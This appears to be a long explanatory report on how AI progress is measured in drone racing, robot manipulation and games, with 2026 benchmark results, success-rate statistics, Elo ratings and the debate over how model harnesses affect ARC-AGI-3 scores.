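| Tracked | Drone using its own sensors | 4.65 | 4.40 | 6 | 0 |
| Untracked | Kim | 5.80 | 5.05 | 63 | 2 |
| Untracked | Drone using its own sensors | 6.02 | 5.92 | 45 | 4 |

In the tracked hall, the drone was faster on average and Kim had by far the best single lap, so the winner depends on whether we compare average or best lap times. In the untracked hall, Kim was ahead on both. The drone's laps there were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds against Kim's 0.40. But three of its four crashes were collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them.

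Something similar happened at the second Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026. TII had the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team came second with 12.832, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). Kim then beat the TII drone five heats to four. According to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

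Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said this was the difference between them: "He fell, and he was able to recover." Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting can disrupt the drone's camera, and that a nearby drone can disturb its sensors enough to make it lose control.

The lap times are hard to compare with those of the year before. The organisers say that the drones were faster and more stable than in the first season, but a single lap took 12 seconds, whereas MonoRace flew two laps in 16.56 seconds in 2025. This suggests that the course or the timing had changed. The Delft drone won the main multi-drone race, after flying into another drone in that type of event in 2025. The January championship therefore had different winners for speed, for racing in a group and for racing head to head, which a person won.

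The AI Grand Prix, a larger contest founded by the American defence company Anduril, followed later in 2026 and attracted about 3,000 teams. The first rounds took place in simulation (Troha, 2026, *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*). Fifteen teams went on to fly real drones at a semi-final in California, and ten of those qualified for a final in Ohio. Every team had identical drones, and no team knew in advance exactly where the gates would be.

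Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes two different approaches. A team from Kazakhstan launched its drone at full speed and crashed it into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew through it carefully and only then looked for the next. One of its developers compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The Czech team came ninth and reached the final. The final is a different test from the semi-final because AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* let teams practise on the course before race day.

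### What limits racing drones

The most obvious bottleneck is perception at high speed. At 28 m/s, a drone taking 90 pictures a second moves 31 centimetres between pictures, and the pictures are blurred. The Korean team that came third in the 2025 time trial used 30 pictures a second, which at that speed would leave gaps of 93 centimetres.

A drone can only carry a small computer, which adds to the problem. TII's system took 24 to 30 milliseconds to find the gates in each picture. At its top speed in the untracked hall, the drone would have flown 50 to 63 centimetres in that time, usually more than a third of the width of a gate's opening. Software can correct for the delay if the delay's length is known. In the Delft team's simulations, this cut the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10.

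Unmodelled aerodynamics matter more as drones get faster. The Delft team added extra drag and propeller effects to their simulator after collecting data at high speed. The forces they measured on the record lap still differed from the simulator's, at times by more than 30%. Training the network on varied physics helped it fly despite these differences.

The Delft network is weak at recovering from collisions, probably because of how it was trained. The simulator ended each practice run as soon as the drone hit a gate, so the network never practised what to do next, whereas a human pilot who clips a gate has probably done it hundreds of times before.

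Other aircraft are a problem partly because a drone can hit them and partly because they stir up the air. The disturbed air affects human pilots too, and Kim complained of "dirty air" from the TII drone. In a race between four autonomous drones in January 2026, two hit gates almost at once, one spun off course and one finished. A drone may win such a race because it is good at avoiding others, or only because the others crashed.

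### From racing to firefighting

A race removes much of what makes practical drone work difficult. In firefighting and military trials, for example, the drone has to find its target first.

The XPRIZE Wildfire finals, held in Alaska in June 2026, tested this directly. According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, each team's autonomous aircraft had ten minutes during an eight-hour trial to find and put out a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, while ignoring decoys such as barbecues and campfires. That area is more than 300,000 times the size of the 2025 race hall. The prize was $11 million.

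Anduril, which founded the AI Grand Prix, entered a fleet of aircraft and failed to detect either of its first two test fires. It had trouble reconciling its machines' observations. The judges let it try a third time. Nobody won the grand prize, but Anduril received a $2.2 million award.

Some of the other teams' difficulties came from logistics and regulation rather than flying or perception. Dryad Networks, a German company, postponed its trial because equipment had not arrived. Another team's capsule for dropping fire suppressant failed to get approval from the US aviation regulator, so the team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags, then withdrew hours before its test. Race organisers who supply the drones, the hall and the gates spare their competitors most of these problems.

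## Robot manipulation

Robot manipulation, the handling of physical objects by machines, is one of the nine abilities that the OECD rates. A robot that loads a dishwasher or folds a shirt works through contact, whereas a racing drone does best when it avoids contact. Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Success rates share a scale of 0 to 100%, which shape errors and lap times do not, but they are still hard to compare when tests differ in their tasks, robots and scoring. In late 2026, the best systems scored 86%, 48% and 36% on three such tests, all of them simulated.

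### Why objects are hard to handle

An error of a few millimetres does no harm while a gripper is moving through the air, but it can knock over a cup when the gripper reaches it. After contact, the result depends on friction, which varies with the material and the grip and which a camera cannot see. Soft objects add to the difficulty because no short list of numbers describes a crumpled shirt, whereas six numbers describe the position and orientation of a cup.

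Robots also lack information that people get through their fingers. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a simulated robot with three cameras and readings from its own joints. One controller in the paper received no contact or force signal, so it had to infer from the camera images and finger positions whether the robot was holding anything. Current images also don't show the contents of a closed fridge or what happened earlier, which matters because a kitchen can look the same at two stages of a recipe that call for different actions.

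Robots also have much less data to learn from than language models do. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*), which would take a person about 15 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, one of the robot models listed in *XPolicyLab* (2026), learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings from real robots. People wrote the text for their own reasons, but somebody has to make most robot recordings specifically for training, often by *teleoperation*, or steering the robot by remote control.

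### How robot policies work

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Many general-purpose policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which start from a network already trained on images and text and then learn to produce movements. Lee traces the approach to Google's RT-2 of July 2023.

Larchenko and colleagues built their policy on π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. The larger part of the network processes the three camera images and the robot's joint positions. A smaller part, the *action expert*, then produces the next 30 commands for the wheels, torso, arms and grippers, which cover one second of movement at the speed of the human demonstrations. The robot carries out the first 26 at double speed, then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

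The network learns to imitate teleoperated demonstrations using a method called *flow matching*. During training, a program mixes each recorded command with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise minus the command. For example, if the recorded command for a joint is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, an equal mixture is 0.6. The correct prediction is 0.8, and subtracting half of that from 0.6 gives back the command, 0.2. To control the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 small steps.

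The same policy handled 100 household tasks, but Larchenko and colleagues gave it a learned label for each task instead of a written instruction, so nobody could ask it to do a task outside that set.

*World action models* predict a robot's movements along with video of the near future. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapted one of these models, Cosmos 3, which has 16 billion parameters. The adapted model predicts about two seconds of movement at a time. The team generated five versions of each movement and typically averaged them, while a second program estimated how far the task had progressed.

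Language models can also control a robot without producing the individual movements. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write short programs that analysed the scene, measured distances and set goals such as a gripper position, which a conventional controller then carried out. Astra first practised each task on training versions and kept notes. On 14 tasks it averaged 0.639 out of 1, against 0.108 for the learned policy. This gap overstates Astra's general advantage, because the team chose tasks on which the learned policy was weak.

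Several newer models have adapted to unfamiliar tools or robots. In a demonstration of the Gen1.5 robot model, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it (极客公园, *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, 2026). Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026) folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all the folding demonstrations it was trained on came from much smaller, hobby-grade hardware, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). These cases show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

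### Household tasks in simulation

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 everyday activities for simulated robots. An annual competition uses some of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulator can represent cloth, poured liquids, heating and cutting, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation*.

In 2026 the BEHAVIOR Challenge set 100 tasks, up from 50 the year before, and supplied 1,950 hours of human demonstrations, 20,000 in all. The average demonstration takes just under six minutes, and a robot gets one and a half times as long as people took on the same task. The organisers count full successes and compute a Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of the goal conditions the robot meets. A robot that meets three of four conditions gets a Q-score of 0.75 but no full success.

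He et al. list the leading 2026 results on hidden versions of the tasks. The 2025 winner's result is from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

| Year | Team | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 | The North Star (1st) | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 | IF1001 (2nd) | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 | Cyber (3rd) | 39.6% | 0.596 |
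| 2026 | Anyverse (4th) | 32.0% | 0.498 |

The best success rate almost quadrupled in a year, even though the robots had less time. Some of the rise may come from the new tasks. In its own test runs, He and colleagues' team, IF1001, succeeded 43.8% of the time on the 50 new tasks and 38.1% on the 50 old ones. The 38.1% is still about three times the 2025 winner's rate on the old tasks, although the 2025 figure is from hidden versions of the tasks and IF1001's 2026 figure is from public versions.

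A system's success rate can vary widely depending on how a team counts successes. IF1001 succeeded about 41% of the time. Using its best past result for each task would have raised that to 55.2%, and using the best for each version of a task would have raised it to 79.5%. He et al. label these two higher figures as cherry-picked. Anyverse's system, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), succeeded in 454 of 1,000 public episodes and completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once. It would be defensible to say that the system solves 88% of household tasks, but its success rate on the hidden versions was 32%. Memory limits forced the team to use a smaller coordinating model on the hidden versions, which may explain part of the drop.

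### When conditions change

A policy trained by imitation may fail when the scene differs from its demonstrations. In 2025 Larchenko and colleagues' system had a Q-score of 0.757 on cooking bacon, and in 2026 its successor scored zero. In seven of the ten 2026 episodes, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any demonstration. The lower shelf probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the policy also scored zero in the other three episodes.

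GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble in room layouts it had not practised in, where 8 of its 17 first attempts succeeded.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this more systematically, with 42 simulated tasks of 50 episodes each. The tasks fall into five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and unfamiliar instructions. In half of the generalisation episodes, the benchmark changes the background, lighting and objects and adds up to 25 pieces of clutter. The training data includes no demonstrations of the tasks in the unfamiliar-instructions group.

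The top RoboDojo success rate was 36.05% at the start of December 2026, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). This figure is a composite index. Chen and colleagues average the five task groups with equal weight so that groups with more tasks don't dominate, so each of the six memory tasks counts twice as much as each of the 12 generalisation tasks.

RoboLab, a simulated test run by NVIDIA, has 120 tasks at three levels of difficulty. AMP1, which uses a language model as an agent, leads with 2,579 successes in 3,000 episodes, or 86.0%. Its success rate falls from 86.8% on simple tasks to 79.1% on complex ones, while that of the much older π0.5 falls from 29.7% to 13.5%.

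Companies that want a robot for a particular job still usually need to adapt a general model. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data and train a version of the company's latest model for their robots. The company says this takes less data and effort than before.

### Trials on physical robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides real-robot trials among evaluators at seven universities, who all use the same model of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies on it without knowing which is which. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and chooses the better one.

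Ratings computed from these choices work much like chess ratings. In the basic version, each policy has an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). If A's ability is higher by 1, A should win about 73% of the time. The team added terms for task difficulty, because when both policies fail completely, the comparison doesn't show which is better.

To check the method, the evaluators ran all seven policies on each of the 612 comparison tasks, which took 4,284 trials. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons matched the full results better than rankings from a conventional test of 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. But the ratings are relative, so a policy can rank first among weak policies while failing most of its tasks. Evaluators also choose their own tasks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change such as a new camera angle.

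By 17 July 2026, RoboArena had collected 10,783 trials in 3,883 sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't finish their assigned trials. The leaderboard now marks entries based on few trials.

RoboDojo also has a physical part, with 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot and ten trials per task. Before each trial, a person resets the objects by matching the live camera picture to an image of the intended layout. Three people score each recording without knowing which policy they are watching. Chen and colleagues kept the set small because of hardware costs, running time, safety and the effort of resetting scenes.

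### What 50 trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, or 80%. The observed rate in 50 trials usually falls within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50) of the true rate p. That margin is about 13 percentage points if p is 67% and 9 points if p is 89%, so 80% is at the edge of the expected range in both cases. The 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from about 67% to 89%.

A robot policy that succeeds in 43 of 50 trials may be no better than one that succeeds in 40. A laboratory would need about 900 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 80% to 85%. At five minutes a trial, that would take 150 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the scenes.

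Larchenko and colleagues had the same problem in simulation. They tested whether rendering images at a lower resolution affected their policy, got 28 successes in 50 episodes against 30 in 50, and reported no measurable effect. A test of that size could easily miss a ten-point difference in success rate. On another task, extra training on human corrections raised the average Q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, but the team couldn't rule out that the gain was due to chance.

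Simulated tests are cheap enough to repeat many times. One team could run 1,000 episodes of its learned policy on rented machines in about 20 hours for about $300. In the BEHAVIOR competition, each success rate on the hidden test comes from 2,000 episodes, so the margin of error is about two points either way. The winner's lead over IF1001 is therefore solid, but the 1.6 points between second and third place could be luck. Agents are much more expensive to test. An episode with GPT-6 Astra took a median of 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

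### Long tasks

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot completes the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete it 95% of the time, the robot would need each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the task. A robot that can notice a failure and try again does much better. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 98%. In practice, a retry rarely has the same chance of success. For example, a dropped cup may have rolled under the table.

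Anyverse built its system around retries. When something goes wrong, the system stops the robot, identifies what happened, and sends a correction to the policy. It allows at most three retries and 60 seconds for each problem. Larchenko and colleagues' policy learned to pick up dropped objects and carry on, although its training data included no recovery examples.

A humanoid robot in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) searched three rooms, cleared a blocked doorway and moved a couch in 7 minutes and 45 seconds. Its developers had calculated that the whole demonstration would succeed less than half the time even if each behaviour worked 90% of the time, which was optimistic. At that rate, a sequence of seven behaviours would already fail more often than it succeeded. The developers attributed their success to carefully preparing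 the starting conditions.

Larchenko and colleagues reviewed the failures on ten tasks in both years of the BEHAVIOR competition. Full successes rose from 20% to 36%, and failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half. Dexterity failures, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, stayed at about 30. The team thinks this is partly because more attempts now reach the difficult steps.

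### Does simulation predict real performance?

NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking of policies correlates strongly with RoboArena's real-robot ratings. Both tests, for example, rank a policy called π0-FAST above π0. The ranking helps buyers choose between policies, but they can't use it to work out how often π0, which succeeded in 5% of its RoboLab episodes, would succeed on a real table. NVIDIA makes the simulation software that many robotics laboratories use, so it has an interest in the result.

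Atreya and colleagues are more cautious, noting that even simulators designed for realism sometimes predict real performance inaccurately. RoboDojo can't show whether simulated results predict physical ones, because Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't build matching pairs of simulated and physical tasks. Jangir et al. (2026), in *RobotArena ∞*, rebuild real scenes in simulation and then vary the textures and the positions of objects. This shows how sensitive a policy is to such changes, but only within the simulation.

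The simulator also paused while GPT-6 Astra decided what to do, and episodes took about 17 times longer than real time. On a real robot, such delays would make little difference when stacking books, but bacon would keep cooking while the model decided.

### Hardware, tools and human help

A success rate measures a whole system, including sensors and engineering that have little to do with the model. AMP1 uses depth images, which give the distance to each point in view, while π0.5 uses ordinary colour images, so the gap between their success rates of 86% and 28% isn't only a difference in intelligence. The basic policy from He and colleagues completed 21.3% of the BEHAVIOR tasks. Adding specialised weights for groups of tasks raised this to 26.9%, and further specialisation and tuning for individual tasks raised it to about 41%.

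GPT-6 Astra's performance also depended on its tools, which Larchenko and colleagues rebuilt several times in the ten days before the deadline. When Astra estimated positions from ordinary images, it missed objects by centimetres, so the team switched to depth images. In their experience, such changes made more difference than the wording of the instructions.

People can also help a robot during a task. Larchenko and colleagues designed their controls so that a human operator could smoothly take over from the policy partway through an episode, and they used these takeovers to collect corrections for training. A company could also have an operator take over when a robot gets stuck in front of customers. Physical Intelligence labels a clip of a customer's robot as playing at double speed, but viewers can't tell whether someone took over remotely unless the company discloses it.

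## Games

Progress is easier to measure in games than in physical domains. The rules are exact, the game is its own simulator, and a program can play thousands of rounds overnight without breaking anything or needing someone to reset the table. Most games also keep score. But researchers still disagree about how to turn the results into one number, and in September 2026 a single model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games, depending on the software around it.

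### Normalised scores on 57 Atari games

For years the standard test was a suite of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The player, usually a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, sees the screen and chooses joystick moves. Averaging the raw scores makes no sense, because a perfect round of Boxing is worth 100 points and a mediocre game of Video Pinball is worth thousands. Researchers therefore convert each score into a *human-normalised score*:

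normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a reference player. Random play corresponds to 0% and the reference player to 100%.

In the Atari game Boxing, the usual reference scores are 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human. Agent57, a DeepMind system, scored 99.93, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Its normalised score is therefore (99.93 − 0.1)/(12.1 − 0.1), or 832%. No agent can do noticeably better, because a match ends when one boxer reaches 100 points. In other games the ceiling is thousands of per cent. A normalised score thus depends partly on how good the reference player was and how far above that player's score the game allows an agent to go.

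### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The next step is to combine the games. In this invented example, three agents play eight games, and the scores are human-normalised percentages.

| Game | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 90 | 130 |
| 2 | 110 | 105 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 120 | 115 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 5 | 30 | 125 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 95 | 140 |
| 7 | 10 | 115 | 125 |
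| 8 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **287.5** | 107.5 | 82.5 |
| **Median** | 40 | 107.5 | **120** |
| **Interquartile mean** | 45 | **107.5** | 92.5 |

Agent A has the best mean because of one enormous score, although it is worse than the human at six of the eight games. Agent C has the best median, although it can't play three of the games at all. Its median would be the same if it scored 100% on those three.

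The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agent B, which is about as good as a person at everything, scores higher on this measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends it for comparing agents because a few extreme scores can't distort it and it uses more of the data than the median does.

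Researchers were also concerned about luck. Two training runs of the same program can end with very different scores, and researchers could often do only a handful of runs per game. On the Atari game Berzerk, Agent57 averaged 31,565 with a spread of ±34,278, while a later system averaged 38,838 with a spread of ±14,784. These results don't show which system is better at Berzerk.

Agarwal and colleagues trained several published algorithms many times on 26 Atari games and found that some conclusions drawn from single averages did not hold up. They recommend resampling the runs at random, recomputing the interquartile mean each time, and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results.

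A weakness of the interquartile mean is that it leaves out an agent's worst games, which may be the ones that matter. *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first system to beat the human reference on all 57 games. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had a higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median (2,382% against 1,933%), but it beat the reference on only 51. Agent57 is the better choice for someone who wants a system that beats the reference on every game, despite its lower averages.

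### How good was the human?

DeepMind's 2015 Atari experiments compared agents with a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours and played rounds of up to five minutes. Later work used the same kind of reference player. In 2019, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued that beating such a player is not "superhuman" and proposed comparing agents with human world records instead. By that standard, the best agents of the time were far behind people on most games.

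Video Pinball shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. Agent57 scored about 992,000, which is 56 times the reference player's 17,668 but only about 1% of the human record of 89 million. The comparison with the record understates the agent's performance, since researchers cut its games off after a set time and record attempts can go on for hours. The game's six-digit counter, which runs out at 999,999, may also have limited its score.

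A good score on a game may also overstate what an agent has learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents' scores fell sharply on altered Atari games, even on simplified versions, which people handled without trouble. This suggests that the agents had learned shortcuts that worked only in the original games.

### Elo ratings

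Games between two players have no score to normalise, only wins, draws and losses. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess uses. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected result, with a draw as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player 100 Elo points ahead should score about 64%, one 200 points ahead 76%, and one 400 points ahead 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where E is the expected score and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a 64% favourite gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. RoboArena rates robot policies on the same curve in different units, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

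An Elo rating, like RoboArena's, is relative to one pool of opponents because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, leads a ranking of AI systems that build interactive 3D scenes, with a rating of 1,271, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). The runner-up has 1,204, so Fable should win about 60% of their comparisons. A casual club chess player might also be rated 1,271, but the two ratings can't be compared because they come from different pools.

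Luck changes the size of rating gaps, so giving two games the same zero point would not make their Elo ratings comparable. A good poker player might win 55% of short matches against a weak one, a gap of only 35 points. Chess beginners and world champions are more than 2,000 points apart. A weak chess player has less chance of a lucky win, so the larger gap does not prove that chess players differ more in skill.

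Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, which can fail even within one game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit a blind spot in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat could beat it. No set of Elo ratings for the three players can predict all of these results.

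Public game arenas use head-to-head matches to compare general-purpose language models. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science contests, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. The result shows which model is better at chess, but specialised chess programs would easily beat both. The arena later added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf.

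### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed to compare AI with people when neither has practised. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how it calibrated the benchmark of the same name. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes anyone who gave up, so a typical person would score below 100%. The baseline is therefore stricter than the word "human" suggests, unlike the Atari reference, which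 was arguably too easy to beat.

The score for a level is the human's action count divided by the AI's, squared, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

These choices can give a lower score to the agent that many people would call the better player. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, while an agent that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

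The score counts only actions in the game, so extra thinking carries no penalty. The foundation spent $18,817, or about $340 a game, to run GPT-6 Astra once through its 55 games for testing commercial models. It paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Progress in 2026 was extremely fast. Scores in the table come from the same 55 games, which the foundation does not publish.

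| Reported | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Once the best systems score 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

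### One model, two scores

The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

In September, a widely shared comparison on ARC-AGI-3 gave Astra 99.9% and its predecessor, Sol, 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already shown in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its score.

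The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses. In its tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on other ARC-AGI-3 games. On another game it scored 0% either way. A score like the 97.1% may measure the ingenuity of the harness's designers. This objection applies less to OpenAI's settings, which are general features for long conversations and contain no advice about puzzles. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the provider's is closer to what a customer would get.

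Harnesses matter even more on the 25 public games, which are easier and open to everyone. Zeng and colleagues reported 99% on these with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far in the game, and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model and counted the better score. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

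It is also unclear what the early failures measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% in March 2026. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and the same model cleared every level. The text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, and public games are easier, so this result doesn't overturn the 0.4% score. But it suggests that the grid format accounted for some of the difficulty. The foundation disagrees, and cites the 97.1% result as evidence that models can read the grids well enough.

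### Exploration, experience and memory

Exploration is a bottleneck when a game gives no sign of progress until the player has done many things right. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room of ladders and hazards to reach a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's 2015 system scored zero. Agent57 addresses this with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains a family of 32 strategies, some rewarded heavily for novelty and others only for points, and a selector learns which to use at each stage of training.

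ARC-AGI-3 scores are an even poorer guide to progress. In a 2025 preview, the best entry scored 12.58% with a network that predicted which actions would change the picture. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that agents could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The number of actions only broke ties, which favored agents that searched as widely as possible. The full benchmark, by contrast, stops an agent on each level after five times the median number of actions humans take.

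The amount of practice needed, or *sample efficiency*, varies enormously:

| System | Practice on each game | At normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 90 billion frames | about 48 years |
| MEME, a faster-learning successor | 200 million frames | about 39 days |
| Agents on the Atari 100k test | 400,000 frames | about 2 hours |

Rankings of game-playing systems depend on how much training each one gets. In the Atari game Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames, less than half the human reference, and 252,890 after 90 billion. MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames. With that much training, it did about as well as the fully trained Agent57 on Asterix but scored a quarter as much on Beam Rider. An average score for either system is hard to interpret unless the amount of training is also reported.

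It isn't obvious how to count a language model's practice. GPT-6 Astra had never played the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, and if only practice on those games counts, it learned each one faster than most people. But it had also trained on far more text than any person could read, and its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. People taking the test also have decades of experience.

Some systems do well with little computing power at test time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's annual competition, using an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent had no training on the test games. The competition's winner scored 72.56% on the final hidden games, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

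*Memory over long play* is the bottleneck at the center of the harness dispute. One ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, so a hundred frames have over 400,000, more than many models can usefully keep in context. Frieder's agent writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that it can consult later. Astra invented its own shorthand for the state of a game. Without such a record, a model may have to rediscover the rules every few moves. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

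## What happens when results from the four domains are combined

Combining results from plasma control, drone racing, manipulation and games means putting numbers with different units and baselines into one formula. The table compares the four domains.

| Domain | Main bottleneck | Unit of success | Reference point | Cost of a trial | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | Machine time, simulator accuracy | Shape error in cm, or no disruption | Another automatic controller | A slot on a scarce machine | No shared series of results |
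| Drone racing | Seeing at speed | Seconds | Champion pilots | A short flight, sometimes a drone | Top speed up 28%, 2022–2025 |
| Robot manipulation | Precise contact | Success rate | Completing the task | About 5 minutes plus resetting, or $0.30 in simulation | BEHAVIOR: 12.4% to 48.2%, 2025–2026 |
| Games | Exploration, memory | Score relative to a person | A human player | About $340 a game for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up: 0.5% to 81.2%, March–December 2026 |

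"Twice as good" means something different in each row. For a plasma controller, it could mean half the shape error, but measurements on the Lausanne tokamak are too imprecise to confirm such an improvement. For a racing drone, it might mean finishing in half the time, but the Delft drone needed only about 13% less time than the fastest human in the knockout.

The winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR competition could double its success rate only once, from 48% to 96%. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that uses more actions than people can double its score on a level by using 29% fewer, because the scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions.

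Growth rates are no easier to combine. The best score rose about 162-fold in games and 3.9-fold in manipulation, while top speed in drone racing rose 1.28-fold. The average of the three is about 56-fold, and nearly all of it comes from games, where the first score was close to zero. If the first model had scored 1% instead of 0.5%, the average would be about 29-fold. The increases were also measured over different periods, from nine months to three years.

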